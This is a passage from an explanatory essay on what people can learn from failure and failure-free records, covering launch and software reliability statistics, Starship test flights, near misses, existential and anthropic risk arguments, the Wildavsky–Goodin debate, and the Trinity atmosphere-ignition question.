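Madsen and Desai found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They estimated that, after a year, organisations retained 89 per cent of the knowledge gained from failures but only 34 per cent of the knowledge gained from successes. They did not measure knowledge directly, but inferred these percentages from how quickly past launches stopped affecting later results. The University of Colorado Denver reported in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that they found little significant learning from success but did not rule it out in other settings.

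The method itself may have produced some of this result. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 trials that each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, whatever had happened before. No learning was possible, yet in the usual regression past failures appeared to make later ones significantly less likely.

If trials are grouped by the number of failures before them, each group is a run of successes ending in one failure, because that failure puts the next trial into the next group. Within a group, the trial that fails always has the most past successes. The regression therefore associates accumulated successes with a higher risk of failure, and it attributes the run of successes after each failure to that failure. Random data can make organisations appear to learn from failure and grow complacent after success.

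Bennett and Snyder then examined more than 111,000 American liver transplants. The usual method again found strong learning from failure, but it found about twice as much in random data with a similar death rate. When they looked at what happened after each death, they found no evidence of learning. If anything, a patient's death within a day of surgery made the next patient at that hospital slightly more likely to die within a day too.

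Bennett and Snyder do not claim to have refuted Madsen and Desai, who used additional controls that may have reduced the problem. Transplants are also a poor guide to rockets, because some patients die despite good surgery, and a hospital may operate again within days, while a failed launch normally leads to a long investigation. Bennett and Snyder looked at only the previous ten operations, so they could have missed slower improvements. Even so, the rocket study is weaker evidence than its precise percentages make it seem.

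*Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate of orbital launches across the industry above 5 per cent and finds no significant improvement in fifty years. That average may hide some learning, because new companies and rockets keep entering it. SpaceX's Falcon 9, for example, launched 117 times from 2020 to 2022 without a failure.

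### Starship's test flights

SpaceX has accepted many more failures while developing Starship, a much larger two-stage rocket that it wants to make fully reusable. The company flew prototypes of the upper stage from 2019 to 2021, several of which exploded, and began launching the whole rocket in April 2023. By mid-November 2026 it had made fifteen launches, of which ten succeeded by the usual count. The table also shows how often both stages came down under control, in the sea or in the arms of the launch tower.

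| Version | Period | Launches | Failed launches | Both stages came down under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | April 2023 – November 2024 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Block 2 | January – October 2025 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Block 3 | May – November 2026 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The first rocket lost several engines, spun out of control and badly damaged its launch pad. SpaceX still called the flight a success because the main aim had been to clear the pad. The company then added a water system to protect the pad and changed how the stages separate. Both stages made controlled splashdowns on the fourth flight, and the tower caught the booster on the fifth.

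The redesigned upper stage then failed on its first three flights, in January, March and May 2025, and another exploded in a ground test that June. The next two flights went well. Block 3 reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released 26 working satellites. On the following flight, according to CBS News' *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket*, a technical problem forced controllers to divert the booster to the sea, where it burst into flames. The next day the tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time, as Miller (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes history as Starship spacecraft caught by launch tower*.

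Fifteen flights of three versions are too few to fit Duane's curve with any confidence, but they show both steady improvement and the setback that a redesign can bring. SpaceX could take this approach because nobody was aboard and it could build another rocket. Other people still bore some of the risk. In January 2025 debris fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course to avoid it.

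### The rule of three

Failure-free evidence is what people can infer about safety from trials in which nothing went wrong. A perfect record makes a high risk unlikely, but it does not imply that the risk is zero. Statisticians can calculate an upper limit on the risk with a simple formula called the rule of three.

Suppose every trial has the same probability p of failing, and one trial does not affect another. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

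(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 successes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3 per cent. If the true probability were higher than that, 100 successes in a row would occur less than one time in twenty.

Falcon 9's 117 successes gave an upper bound of about 2.6 per cent on its probability of failure. The rocket then passed 300 successes in a row before an upper stage failed in July 2024. The approximation is too rough for Starship's four Block 3 launches, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 per cent, so four successes are weak evidence that the fifth launch will succeed.

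The space shuttle shows how far confidence can exceed the evidence. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave figures nearer 1 in 100. The 24 flights before Challenger's last had all returned their crews safely, which gave an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the chance of a loss per flight. The managers would have needed some 300,000 safe flights to support their figure from the flight record alone. Two of the shuttle programme's 135 flights ended in disaster.

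A single failure can be far more informative than a single success. If a machine fails on its tenth trial, a claim that it fails only once in a million trials becomes very hard to believe, whereas ten successes would barely have supported the claim. Engineers may also be able to trace the failure to a specific cause. After a success, they cannot tell whether the machine has no fault or has one that has not yet caused a failure.

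### Proving one failure in a billion hours

The same calculation works for machines that run continuously. If a machine fails at a constant rate r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ, and the upper bound on r after t hours without a failure is about 3/t. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running side by side would still need about 340 years, and one failure would lengthen the test by more than half.

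Regulators have good reason to want such a low rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in thirty years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the total risk is higher.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could get around the problem. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a requirement ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Such a computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 of them at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

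Growth models do not help much. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers had removed six faults from a program one at a time, while its chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. They calculated that if later repairs continued the trend, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

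Faster testing helps only with some systems. If a program acts once a day and engineers can test each action in a tenth of a second, they could reach the target in about sixteen months. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, and a test may take longer than the real operation because somebody has to check the answer.

The most promising alternative was to have separate teams write three versions of the same program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could then test each version to one failure in a million and calculate the failure rate of the combined system. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed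 together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Using several versions still improved reliability, but by much less than multiplying the individual failure rates would suggest.

Testing whether failures are independent leads back to the original problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Joint failures would then be about a thousand times more frequent than if the versions failed independently, yet a hundred years of testing would probably show none. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up trying to prove by experiment that they have met the original one.

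### Adding other evidence

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it after seeing test results. Someone who starts with no idea of the rate and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it will run another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and a program would need to run for a billion hours without a failure to have the same chance of lasting a billion more.

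People usually know something about a program before they test it, such as who built it and how. But a developer's good record supports only modest confidence. If all ten of a developer's earlier projects met their targets, Laplace's rule of succession still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long failure-free test improves the estimate, but not dramatically. Someone who predicts a million hours without failure from a 1,000-hour test must have more or less believed in the million hours before the test began.

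Later Bayesian work makes better use of partial confidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked what an expert who is not quite certain can safely claim. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that an emergency shutdown system fails no more than once in every 100,000 times it is needed. At worst, the remaining 1 per cent of doubt could mean that the system always fails. The cautious estimate of the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 100, a thousand times worse than the figure the engineer believes.

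Tests can remove most of that penalty, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. If the system passes 1,000 realistic tests, the worst-case estimate falls to about 1.4 in 100,000. For an engineer who had been only 90 per cent sure, it would fall to about 5 in 100,000. The rule of three alone would give an upper bound of 300 in 100,000, so these low estimates depend mostly on the engineer's prior confidence. For a target of one in a billion, an engineer who was already 99 per cent sure of meeting it would need nearly four million clean tests to bring the worst case down to about two in a billion. That is far fewer than the three billion the rule of three would require, but the engineer would also need good grounds for being 99 per cent sure.

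Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed another approach for systems with a backup. The main system can be complicated, while the backup is simple enough that engineers may be able to show it has no faults. The chance that both fail on the same occasion is no greater than the chance that the main system fails multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect. If those chances are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in a million. The calculation doesn't assume that two faulty programs fail independently. But the person making the two estimates may be wrong about both for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of what the system has to do.

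Measuring reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and argues that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Ashmore also doubts that measuring it is practical in every case. Tests can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 occasions quite well, but the difficulty grows in proportion as the target becomes stricter.

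### When the next trial is different

All these figures assume that future trials will resemble past ones, and Duane's model, the rule of three and the Bayesian formulas cannot show that they will. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a test result from one environment into a prediction for another.

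The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about forty seconds after lift-off in June 1996. Its navigation software had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, which made one number too large for the program to store. The main and backup computers ran the same software, so both shut down. More successful flights of Ariane 4 would have increased confidence without revealing the fault.

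A product can also change while it is in use. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990. That day, a fault in a recent software update spread from switch to switch and disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

Adding up hours from many units can hide a similar problem. A thousand new aircraft flying for one year provide a thousand years of experience, but none of it comes from a twenty-year-old aircraft or includes a once-in-a-century storm. If all the aircraft share a weakness that only such a storm would expose, engineers learn almost nothing about it from those thousand years without a failure.

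### Near misses

A near miss contains evidence of danger, but it ends like a success, and people often treat it as one. On several shuttle flights before Challenger's last, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the "normalization of deviance". In January 1986, a seal failed on Challenger, and all seven people aboard died.

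NASA made a similar mistake with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. In October 2002 a piece broke off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. The mission succeeded and, according to the University of Colorado Denver, NASA did little to follow up. Three months later foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing another crew of seven. This time investigators examined 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. strategy+business reports that Madsen and Desai also found that organisations are generally poor at learning from near misses and small failures.

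Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were at the time, but experiments support the same conclusion. In a 2008 study by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people, including some NASA staff, judged the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped disaster by luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another exercise, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had survived similar storms were more likely to drive, although everyone had the same figures for the danger.

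Near misses can also make people more careful, as airline safety reporting shows. The effect depends largely on whether people notice how close the harm came. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people were less willing to buy insurance after reading that earlier storms had left a house undamaged. The effect disappeared when the description also mentioned a tree that had crushed a neighbour's car.

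## Why does the method break down when a failure is global and irreversible?

Nobody can learn from an irrecoverable failure, so people have to find another way to identify the faults that could cause one. They can still learn a great deal from smaller failures of the same technology.

### The argument in steps

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can learn from a failure only if somebody remains who can use the lesson.
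2. Some technologies could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to use it.
3. New, complex designs seldom work properly the first time.
4. So people cannot make such technologies safe by waiting for an irrecoverable failure and then correcting its cause.

Learning from failure logically requires survivors, because someone has to correct the design and try again. Whether any technology could fail badly enough to leave none is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between technologies. How often new designs work the first time is also an empirical question. Even if they usually did, the method would still break down when a failure left no survivors, but this would be much less worrying because designs would rarely need correcting.

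Engineering history mostly supports the claim about new designs. The first Ariane 5 broke up, the first Starship spun out of control, and the Comet went into service with a cabin that could burst. But the Saturn V Moon rocket worked on its first launch in 1967, and the space shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight in 1981. Engineers had spent years testing engines and other parts of both on the ground, where they could recover from failures. A design that works the first time can still have a fatal fault. The shuttle flew from the start with the kind of booster seals and foam insulation that later led to the loss of two crews.

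Someone could accept every step of this argument and still think that calculation and small tests can make the risk of a planetary-scale technology low enough to justify building it. The argument also doesn't imply that such a technology will fail.

### Bostrom's existential risks

The best-known statement of the point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A risk is global if it threatens all of humankind. It is "endurable" if people could recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would kill them or permanently ruin their prospects. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, would be endurable, though Bostrom stresses that endurable does not mean acceptable.

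Bostrom's terminal outcomes include both extinction and disasters that people survive but that permanently end their chance to develop further. The survivors might fully understand their mistake and still be unable to correct it.

Bostrom argues that people learned to handle danger by living through accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and wars, which happened many times and always left survivors. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would need to foresee new kinds of threat, act before anything had gone wrong and accept the moral and economic costs of doing so. He expects them to find this hard. Nobody has witnessed such a disaster, so people may not fear it enough. Markets will also probably supply too little prevention, because it benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it.

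Bostrom's claim is true almost by definition for a disaster that really is terminal, but it is much harder to say which dangers belong in that category. Bostrom includes any danger that people cannot rule out with the knowledge they have, even if it later turns out to have been physically impossible. He therefore counts all-out nuclear war as an existential risk without claiming that it would kill everyone. This is a sensible rule for making decisions, because people can act only on what they know. It also makes the category very large, because people cannot rule out many dangers.

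Bostrom accepts that we can learn something from smaller events. In a footnote he points out that impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate how often a species-destroying one will hit. But he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

### Lessons that cost too much

Even a recoverable failure can be a bad way to learn. In 1991 Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who studied organisations such as air traffic control that try to run almost without failure, observed that some failures do more harm than their lessons are worth. That comparison can serve as a test of whether to rely on trial and error, and it applies to many more technologies than Bostrom's category does.

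The 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, India, is a clear example. Morone and Woodhouse count at least two thousand dead and nearly two hundred thousand injured. The storage tank's cooling unit was off, apparently to save money. Staff ignored the rising pressure because the gauges often malfunctioned, and the spare tank that should have taken the excess was full. Chemical companies around the world learned from the disaster and reviewed their safety procedures. But an inspector could have found most of these faults on a routine visit. Morone and Woodhouse remark that it should hardly have taken a catastrophe to reveal the hazard.

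Many people would say that the lessons of the Comet crashes were valuable, but not that anyone should have died for them. It is hard to judge in advance whether a failure's lessons will outweigh its losses, because their value depends on how many people will use them later. The judgment also weighs one group's losses against another's gains. It is easy for an irrecoverable failure, because nobody can use the lessons and they therefore have no value.

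### A worked example

Suppose a new design fails in half its trials. After each failure the engineers find a fault and repair it, which halves the chance of failure. After k failures the chance that the next trial fails is

(1/2)ᵏ⁺¹

so after nine failures it is 1 in 1,024, or just under one in a thousand.

The failures come more slowly as the design improves. On average, the engineers wait two trials for the first failure, another four for the second and another 512 for the ninth, so all nine take 1,022 trials. The design is still improving very fast. In Duane's model with an α of 0.5, cutting the failure rate by the same factor of 512 would take about 262,000 times as much testing.

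Suppose that the first failure is irrecoverable. The engineers are just as skilled, but half the time the first trial is their last. If they learn nothing from successes, the chance of failure remains one half, and their chance of getting through ten trials is 1 in 1,024. They never make any of the nine corrections. To match the safety of the other engineers' final design, they would have to find all nine faults before the first trial, through calculation or tests in which failure does no lasting harm.

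Most real technologies fall between these cases because they can fail in both small and large ways. The outcome then depends heavily on what proportion of failures are irrecoverable. The table shows the chance of surviving all nine failures for several proportions.

| Chance that a given failure is irrecoverable | Chance of surviving nine failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 39% |
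| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0 |

If only one failure in a hundred is irrecoverable, people will probably survive all nine failures and end up with a much safer design. People who say that small failures teach enough would be mostly right about such a technology, although a 9 per cent chance of irrecoverable failure is still high when everybody is exposed to it. If half the failures are irrecoverable, one will almost certainly happen before the ninth.

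The example assumes that small and large failures have the same causes, so that fixing the causes of small failures prevents large ones. This is often roughly true. A crack that bursts a test cabin in a water tank would also burst one full of passengers. But some faults appear only at full scale, as with the fluorocarbons in spray cans, and no number of small failures will reveal these. The proportion of irrecoverable failures may also grow as a technology spreads. A mistake that harms a few hundred people in a trial might be much harder to contain after worldwide deployment.

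### Repeated exposure

Even a small chance of irrecoverable failure becomes a large one if people take it often enough. With a 1 per cent risk of ruin per trial, the chance of surviving 100 independent trials is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. It drops to a half after only 69 trials, and after 500 it is below 1 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 trials, people would need to reduce the risk to about 1 in 950 per trial.

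A recoverable accident would lead engineers to reduce the risk for later trials, but here the first accident ends the series, so the risk stays at 1 per cent per trial unless people reduce it in some other way. Reducing it early greatly improves the chance of surviving, which is about 98 per cent, however many trials follow, if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves after each one. People would have to achieve this by learning from successes, near misses, small tests and theory.

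Each year in which several countries keep large nuclear arsenals ready for use is also a trial, even if not a deliberate experiment, because something could go wrong. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the rule of three, those 81 years give an upper bound of just under 4 per cent on the annual chance of nuclear war, if that chance has been constant. If it had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding a nuclear war until now. Such a war would not necessarily be irrecoverable, since many people might survive, but the same arithmetic applies to any disaster that people have so far avoided.

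### Looking back as a survivor

People may also read too much into a clean record, because if an irrecoverable failure had happened, they would not be there to count it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors underestimate the risk of such a catastrophe because they can only look back on a history they survived. Its simplest example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in a certain period and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Among 1,000 planets like the Earth, eruptions would occur on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who used this share as their estimate would be too low, since the true chance was 50 per cent, or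 5.5 times as high.

The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody survives an eruption, every inhabited planet has a clean record, whether eruptions are common or rare. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe them out. For example, nobody could find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck the Earth in the past million years, because such an impact would have prevented anyone from being here to look.

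Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards, including asteroids, giant eruptions and exploding stars. They think the bias matters most when an estimate depends on the Earth's own history. Other evidence can reduce the bias. For example, astronomers can count dangerous asteroids directly, and that count does not depend on whether one has already hit the Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that people could never find their own extinction in the historical record but denies that this makes the record misleading. What people should believe depends on their evidence, which includes their long survival. If deadly eruptions were frequent, people would be very unlikely to have survived this long.

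Thomas explains the mistake with a fishing net. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. She can't learn anything about smaller fish from her catch, because they would have slipped through. People who could not have observed their own extinction seem to be in the same position. But suppose Sarah also knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas thinks people's late arrival in the Earth's history is informative in the same way.

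*Anthropic Shadow* also covers disasters that some people survive, and Thomas's argument about these is more surprising. Suppose Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time it does, there is a known chance that his dog will bark, but the dog never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. If there were k heads and the dog ignores each one with probability q, the chance of silence is qᵏ, whatever the coin's bias. An eruption corresponds to heads, and a fatal eruption to heads followed by a bark. Once people have counted the eruptions in the geological record, the fact that none was fatal gives them no reason to revise their estimate of how often eruptions happen.

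According to Thomas, two effects cancel out. Long survival is evidence that dangerous events are rare, but among planets that have survived equally long, the record tends to show fewer such events than the true rate would suggest. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on the second effect, and their example fixes the true chance at 50 per cent, so survival cannot lower the estimate. Thomas concludes that the observed rate is a fair guide when people do not know the true rate and have a long record.

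One could object that Jacob would exist whatever the dog did, whereas people exist only because no eruption was fatal. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who faces no danger and studies Earth's history from outside. She should draw the ordinary conclusion from the record, and Thomas argues that a person on Earth with the same information should agree with her. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum essay, makes a similar comparison with a disaster that permanently turns the sky green and kills nobody.

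*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, another online essay, applies the idea to the Cold War. Suppose people start out thinking that the Cold War's chance of causing extinction was either 99 per cent or 10 per cent, and that both are equally likely. Survival was 90 times as likely if the risk was 10 per cent, so after surviving, they should put the probability that it was 99 per cent at only 1.1 per cent.

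Thomas seems to have the better argument about long records, because it would be odd for the Martian and the person on Earth to disagree when they know the same facts. His argument is less reassuring about new technologies. Life on Earth has survived for billions of years, but a new technology may have a clean record of only a few years or a few trials. Even without any bias, such a record is compatible with a risk of several per cent. The Cold War example also compares two extreme possibilities. Survival is strong evidence against a 99 per cent risk, but only weak evidence for a 1 per cent risk over a 10 per cent one.

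### Wildavsky's case against trial without error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, believed that trying to prevent every error was itself dangerous. Early in 1979 he published "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" in *American Scientist*. The Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the same magazine, Wildavsky (1979) explained why the accident had not changed his mind. "Trial without error" was his name for the demand that nobody try anything until they know it is safe.

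Wildavsky's first argument is that people cannot learn without error. Scientists make progress by rejecting theories that fail, and voters improve their government by removing bad officials. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. If people make fewer trials, they find fewer mistakes and leave more of them uncorrected. Wildavsky thought that the steam engine would never have survived a demand for safety in advance, and he was surely right, given how often early steamboat boilers exploded.

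He also argues that choosing not to act has its own risks. A country that gives up nuclear power still has to get electricity from somewhere, so nuclear power should be compared with the alternatives. If the alternatives cost more, poor people suffer most, in health as well as income. *Econlib*'s article on risk, which Wildavsky wrote with his son Adam, makes the same criticism of the precautionary principle. Under the version San Francisco adopted in 2003, the city should not postpone protective measures merely because scientists are uncertain about a serious or irreversible threat. The Wildavskys object that the principle's supporters assume these measures do no harm.

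This argument applies even when the possible failure is irrecoverable. Suppose that humanity already faces a 0.1 per cent chance of irrecoverable disaster each year, and that a new technology would remove it but has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster when people first use it. Waiting ten years would expose humanity to about a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the same as using the technology now. Waiting fifty years would expose it to a chance of nearly 5 per cent, even if the delay made the technology perfectly safe. But the calculation works only for a technology that protects people from something equally bad. If its main benefit is cheaper electricity, people can wait fifty years and still be able to adopt it.

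Most of the letter concerns the choice between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which is the ability to recover from dangers that nobody predicted. According to Econlib, anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience takes much less foresight, but it needs resources that are useful against almost any problem, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, good communications and capable organisations.

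Wildavsky thought that people who tried to anticipate everything would use up these resources. Far more things could go wrong than ever have, and guarding against all of them is extremely expensive. Small firms cannot afford it, so a few large organisations end up doing most of the work, and they all protect themselves in much the same way. Wildavsky accepted that this would make serious harm less likely, but he expected any surprise that got through to be more catastrophic, because everybody would have fewer reserves and respond in the same mistaken way. He preferred several sources of energy, so that trouble with one would not be a disaster.

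### The case in *Searching for Safety*

Wildavsky developed these ideas in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay by the sociologist James Short (1990), explains the three principles on which the book rests. The first is that people can never be certain about the effects of what they do. The second is that safety and harm come from the same objects and actions, so a ban that removes one also removes some of the other. The third, which Wildavsky calls the rule of sacrifice, is that a whole system can be stable only if its parts take risks. In a competitive market, for example, individual firms fail while the economy as a whole adapts. Wildavsky concludes that people should judge a technology by its net benefit, not by whether it does any harm.

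The book also argues that richer societies are safer. Econlib cites an estimate by the lawyer Peter Huber that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces the risks to a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, agrees that wealth has made people safer on average but doubts that every further increase in wealth makes them safer still. Life expectancy was much higher in Utah than in wealthier Nevada, and more infants died in the United States than in most industrialised countries. Short adds that governments deserve some credit for the improvement, because they monitored public health and discovered hazards that people didn't know they were living with.

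Three Mile Island provides some support for Wildavsky. Morone and Woodhouse report that the accident exposed people living within fifty miles, on average, to less than 1 per cent of the radiation they normally get from natural sources in a year. The accident also taught experts things they had not learned from analysis. They had assumed that a melting core could not be stopped and would go through the floor of the building, but the commission that investigated the accident thought that even a completely melted core would probably have solidified on the floor. Some later studies suggested that earlier estimates of how much radioactive material a serious accident would release were between ten and a thousand times too high.

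But better research and closer attention to near misses might have taught engineers much of this without an accident. Morone and Woodhouse found that researchers had done almost no work on core melts in the 1960s and 1970s, although a melted core was the main danger to the public. Several years before the accident, the Davis-Besse reactor had a problem like the one that set it off. Regulators received a report but apparently lost track of it among thousands of others.

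### Goodin's reply

The political philosopher Robert Goodin answered Wildavsky in 1980, in an article on the ethics of nuclear power. He argued that trial and error is suitable only when people have good reason to expect errors to be small and can recognise and correct them quickly. Otherwise, they may do far too much harm in the course of learning. He thought nuclear power met neither condition. The physical processes that allow small reactor accidents also allow very large ones, and radiation from leaking waste might do harm that appeared only after it was too late to correct the error.

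Goodin's conditions are close to those Morone and Woodhouse later set out, and they do not rule out learning from failure in most of Wildavsky's examples. A steam boiler explosion can kill dozens of people, but it cannot destroy the engineering profession. Voters can remove a bad government as long as it still holds elections. In both cases, the error is small compared with the society that learns from it.

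Under Wildavsky's own rule of sacrifice, the parts of a system can take risks for the benefit of the whole only if a failure stays within the part. When a single trial exposes the whole world, there is no larger system to benefit from the sacrifice. Resilience would fail too, because it depends on wealth, knowledge and working organisations, which an irrecoverable failure would destroy or leave nobody able to use. Short raises a related worry that damage to the natural world had built up over centuries of industrial development and might be approaching a point beyond which recovery was impossible.

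Short also objects that Wildavsky pays too little attention to fairness. A policy can produce a net benefit while harming people who never agreed to the risk, and the promise of greater safety for others is unlikely to console them. The objection becomes stronger as a trial grows, because people can refuse to board a new aircraft they distrust but cannot opt out of a trial that covers the planet.

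### What Wildavsky conceded

Wildavsky did not recommend trial and error for everything. In the 1979 letter, he says the choice is how to balance anticipation and resilience, since leaving everything to resilience would overwhelm people's ability to respond. He would guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. He also says he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because the country would then depend too much on one source.

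In his book, according to Short, Wildavsky prefers anticipation when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, he prefers to rely more on resilience. He also agrees in the book that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Goodin allowed trial and error where mistakes are small and quickly corrected, so the two men agreed about a wide range of ordinary technologies.

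Wildavsky and Goodin differed most about dangers that are both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. Wildavsky's rule favours resilience here, because nobody knows enough to anticipate the harm. Goodin's conditions and Bostrom's later argument imply that waiting for errors is least acceptable in this case. In his version of the rule, Katzman recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic and resilience for unfamiliar ones, but he doesn't say what to do if an unfamiliar technology could cause a catastrophe. Neither strategy works well then, because people may not know enough to prevent the failure and may not survive to learn from it.

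They also disagreed about who should have to prove what. Wildavsky thought it almost impossible to prove that a technology will do no harm, because critics can always suggest another way for something to go wrong. He was right that a bare possibility cannot be enough to stop a technology, since people can imagine an irreversible disaster resulting from almost any invention, including one that would prevent other disasters. But his letter contains no rule for how likely an irrecoverable failure has to be before people should stop relying on resilience. In the worked example above, survival was likely if 1 per cent of failures were irrecoverable and unlikely if 10 per cent were.

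Wildavsky's most useful proposal for planetary-scale technologies may be his advice, which Short quotes from the book, to "sample the unknown in small doses". Someone who accepts Goodin's conditions can agree if a small dose exists, its effects appear in time and they reveal what a large dose would do. Whether all three are true depends on the technology, and a weapon, a microbe and a cloud of particles in the upper atmosphere differ greatly in each respect.

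## What did nuclear testing establish, and what could it not test?

Governments have exploded more than two thousand nuclear devices and know very well how the devices behave. But no two countries have fought a nuclear war, so nobody has comparable knowledge of the disaster people fear most. Engineers could test reactor parts and build small models, but they learned some of the most important lessons about reactors from three serious accidents.

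### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb, which splits heavy atomic nuclei, might get hot enough to fuse light nuclei in the air or the sea. The energy released by fusion might then heat the surrounding air until it reacted too. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the feared result as a runaway reaction that would quickly consume the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "the ultimate catastrophe".

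The physicists could not use trial and error to find out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A small explosion that left the air unharmed would not have shown that a larger one was safe, and no one could have recovered from a failure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, soon calculated that ignition was practically impossible. Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico. The physicists were satisfied that ignition would not happen before they set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, though Enrico Fermi reportedly offered to take bets before the test on whether the air would ignite.

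The best-known version of the calculation is a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, by which time five bombs had exploded, though Hackaday mistakenly places it about six months before Trinity.

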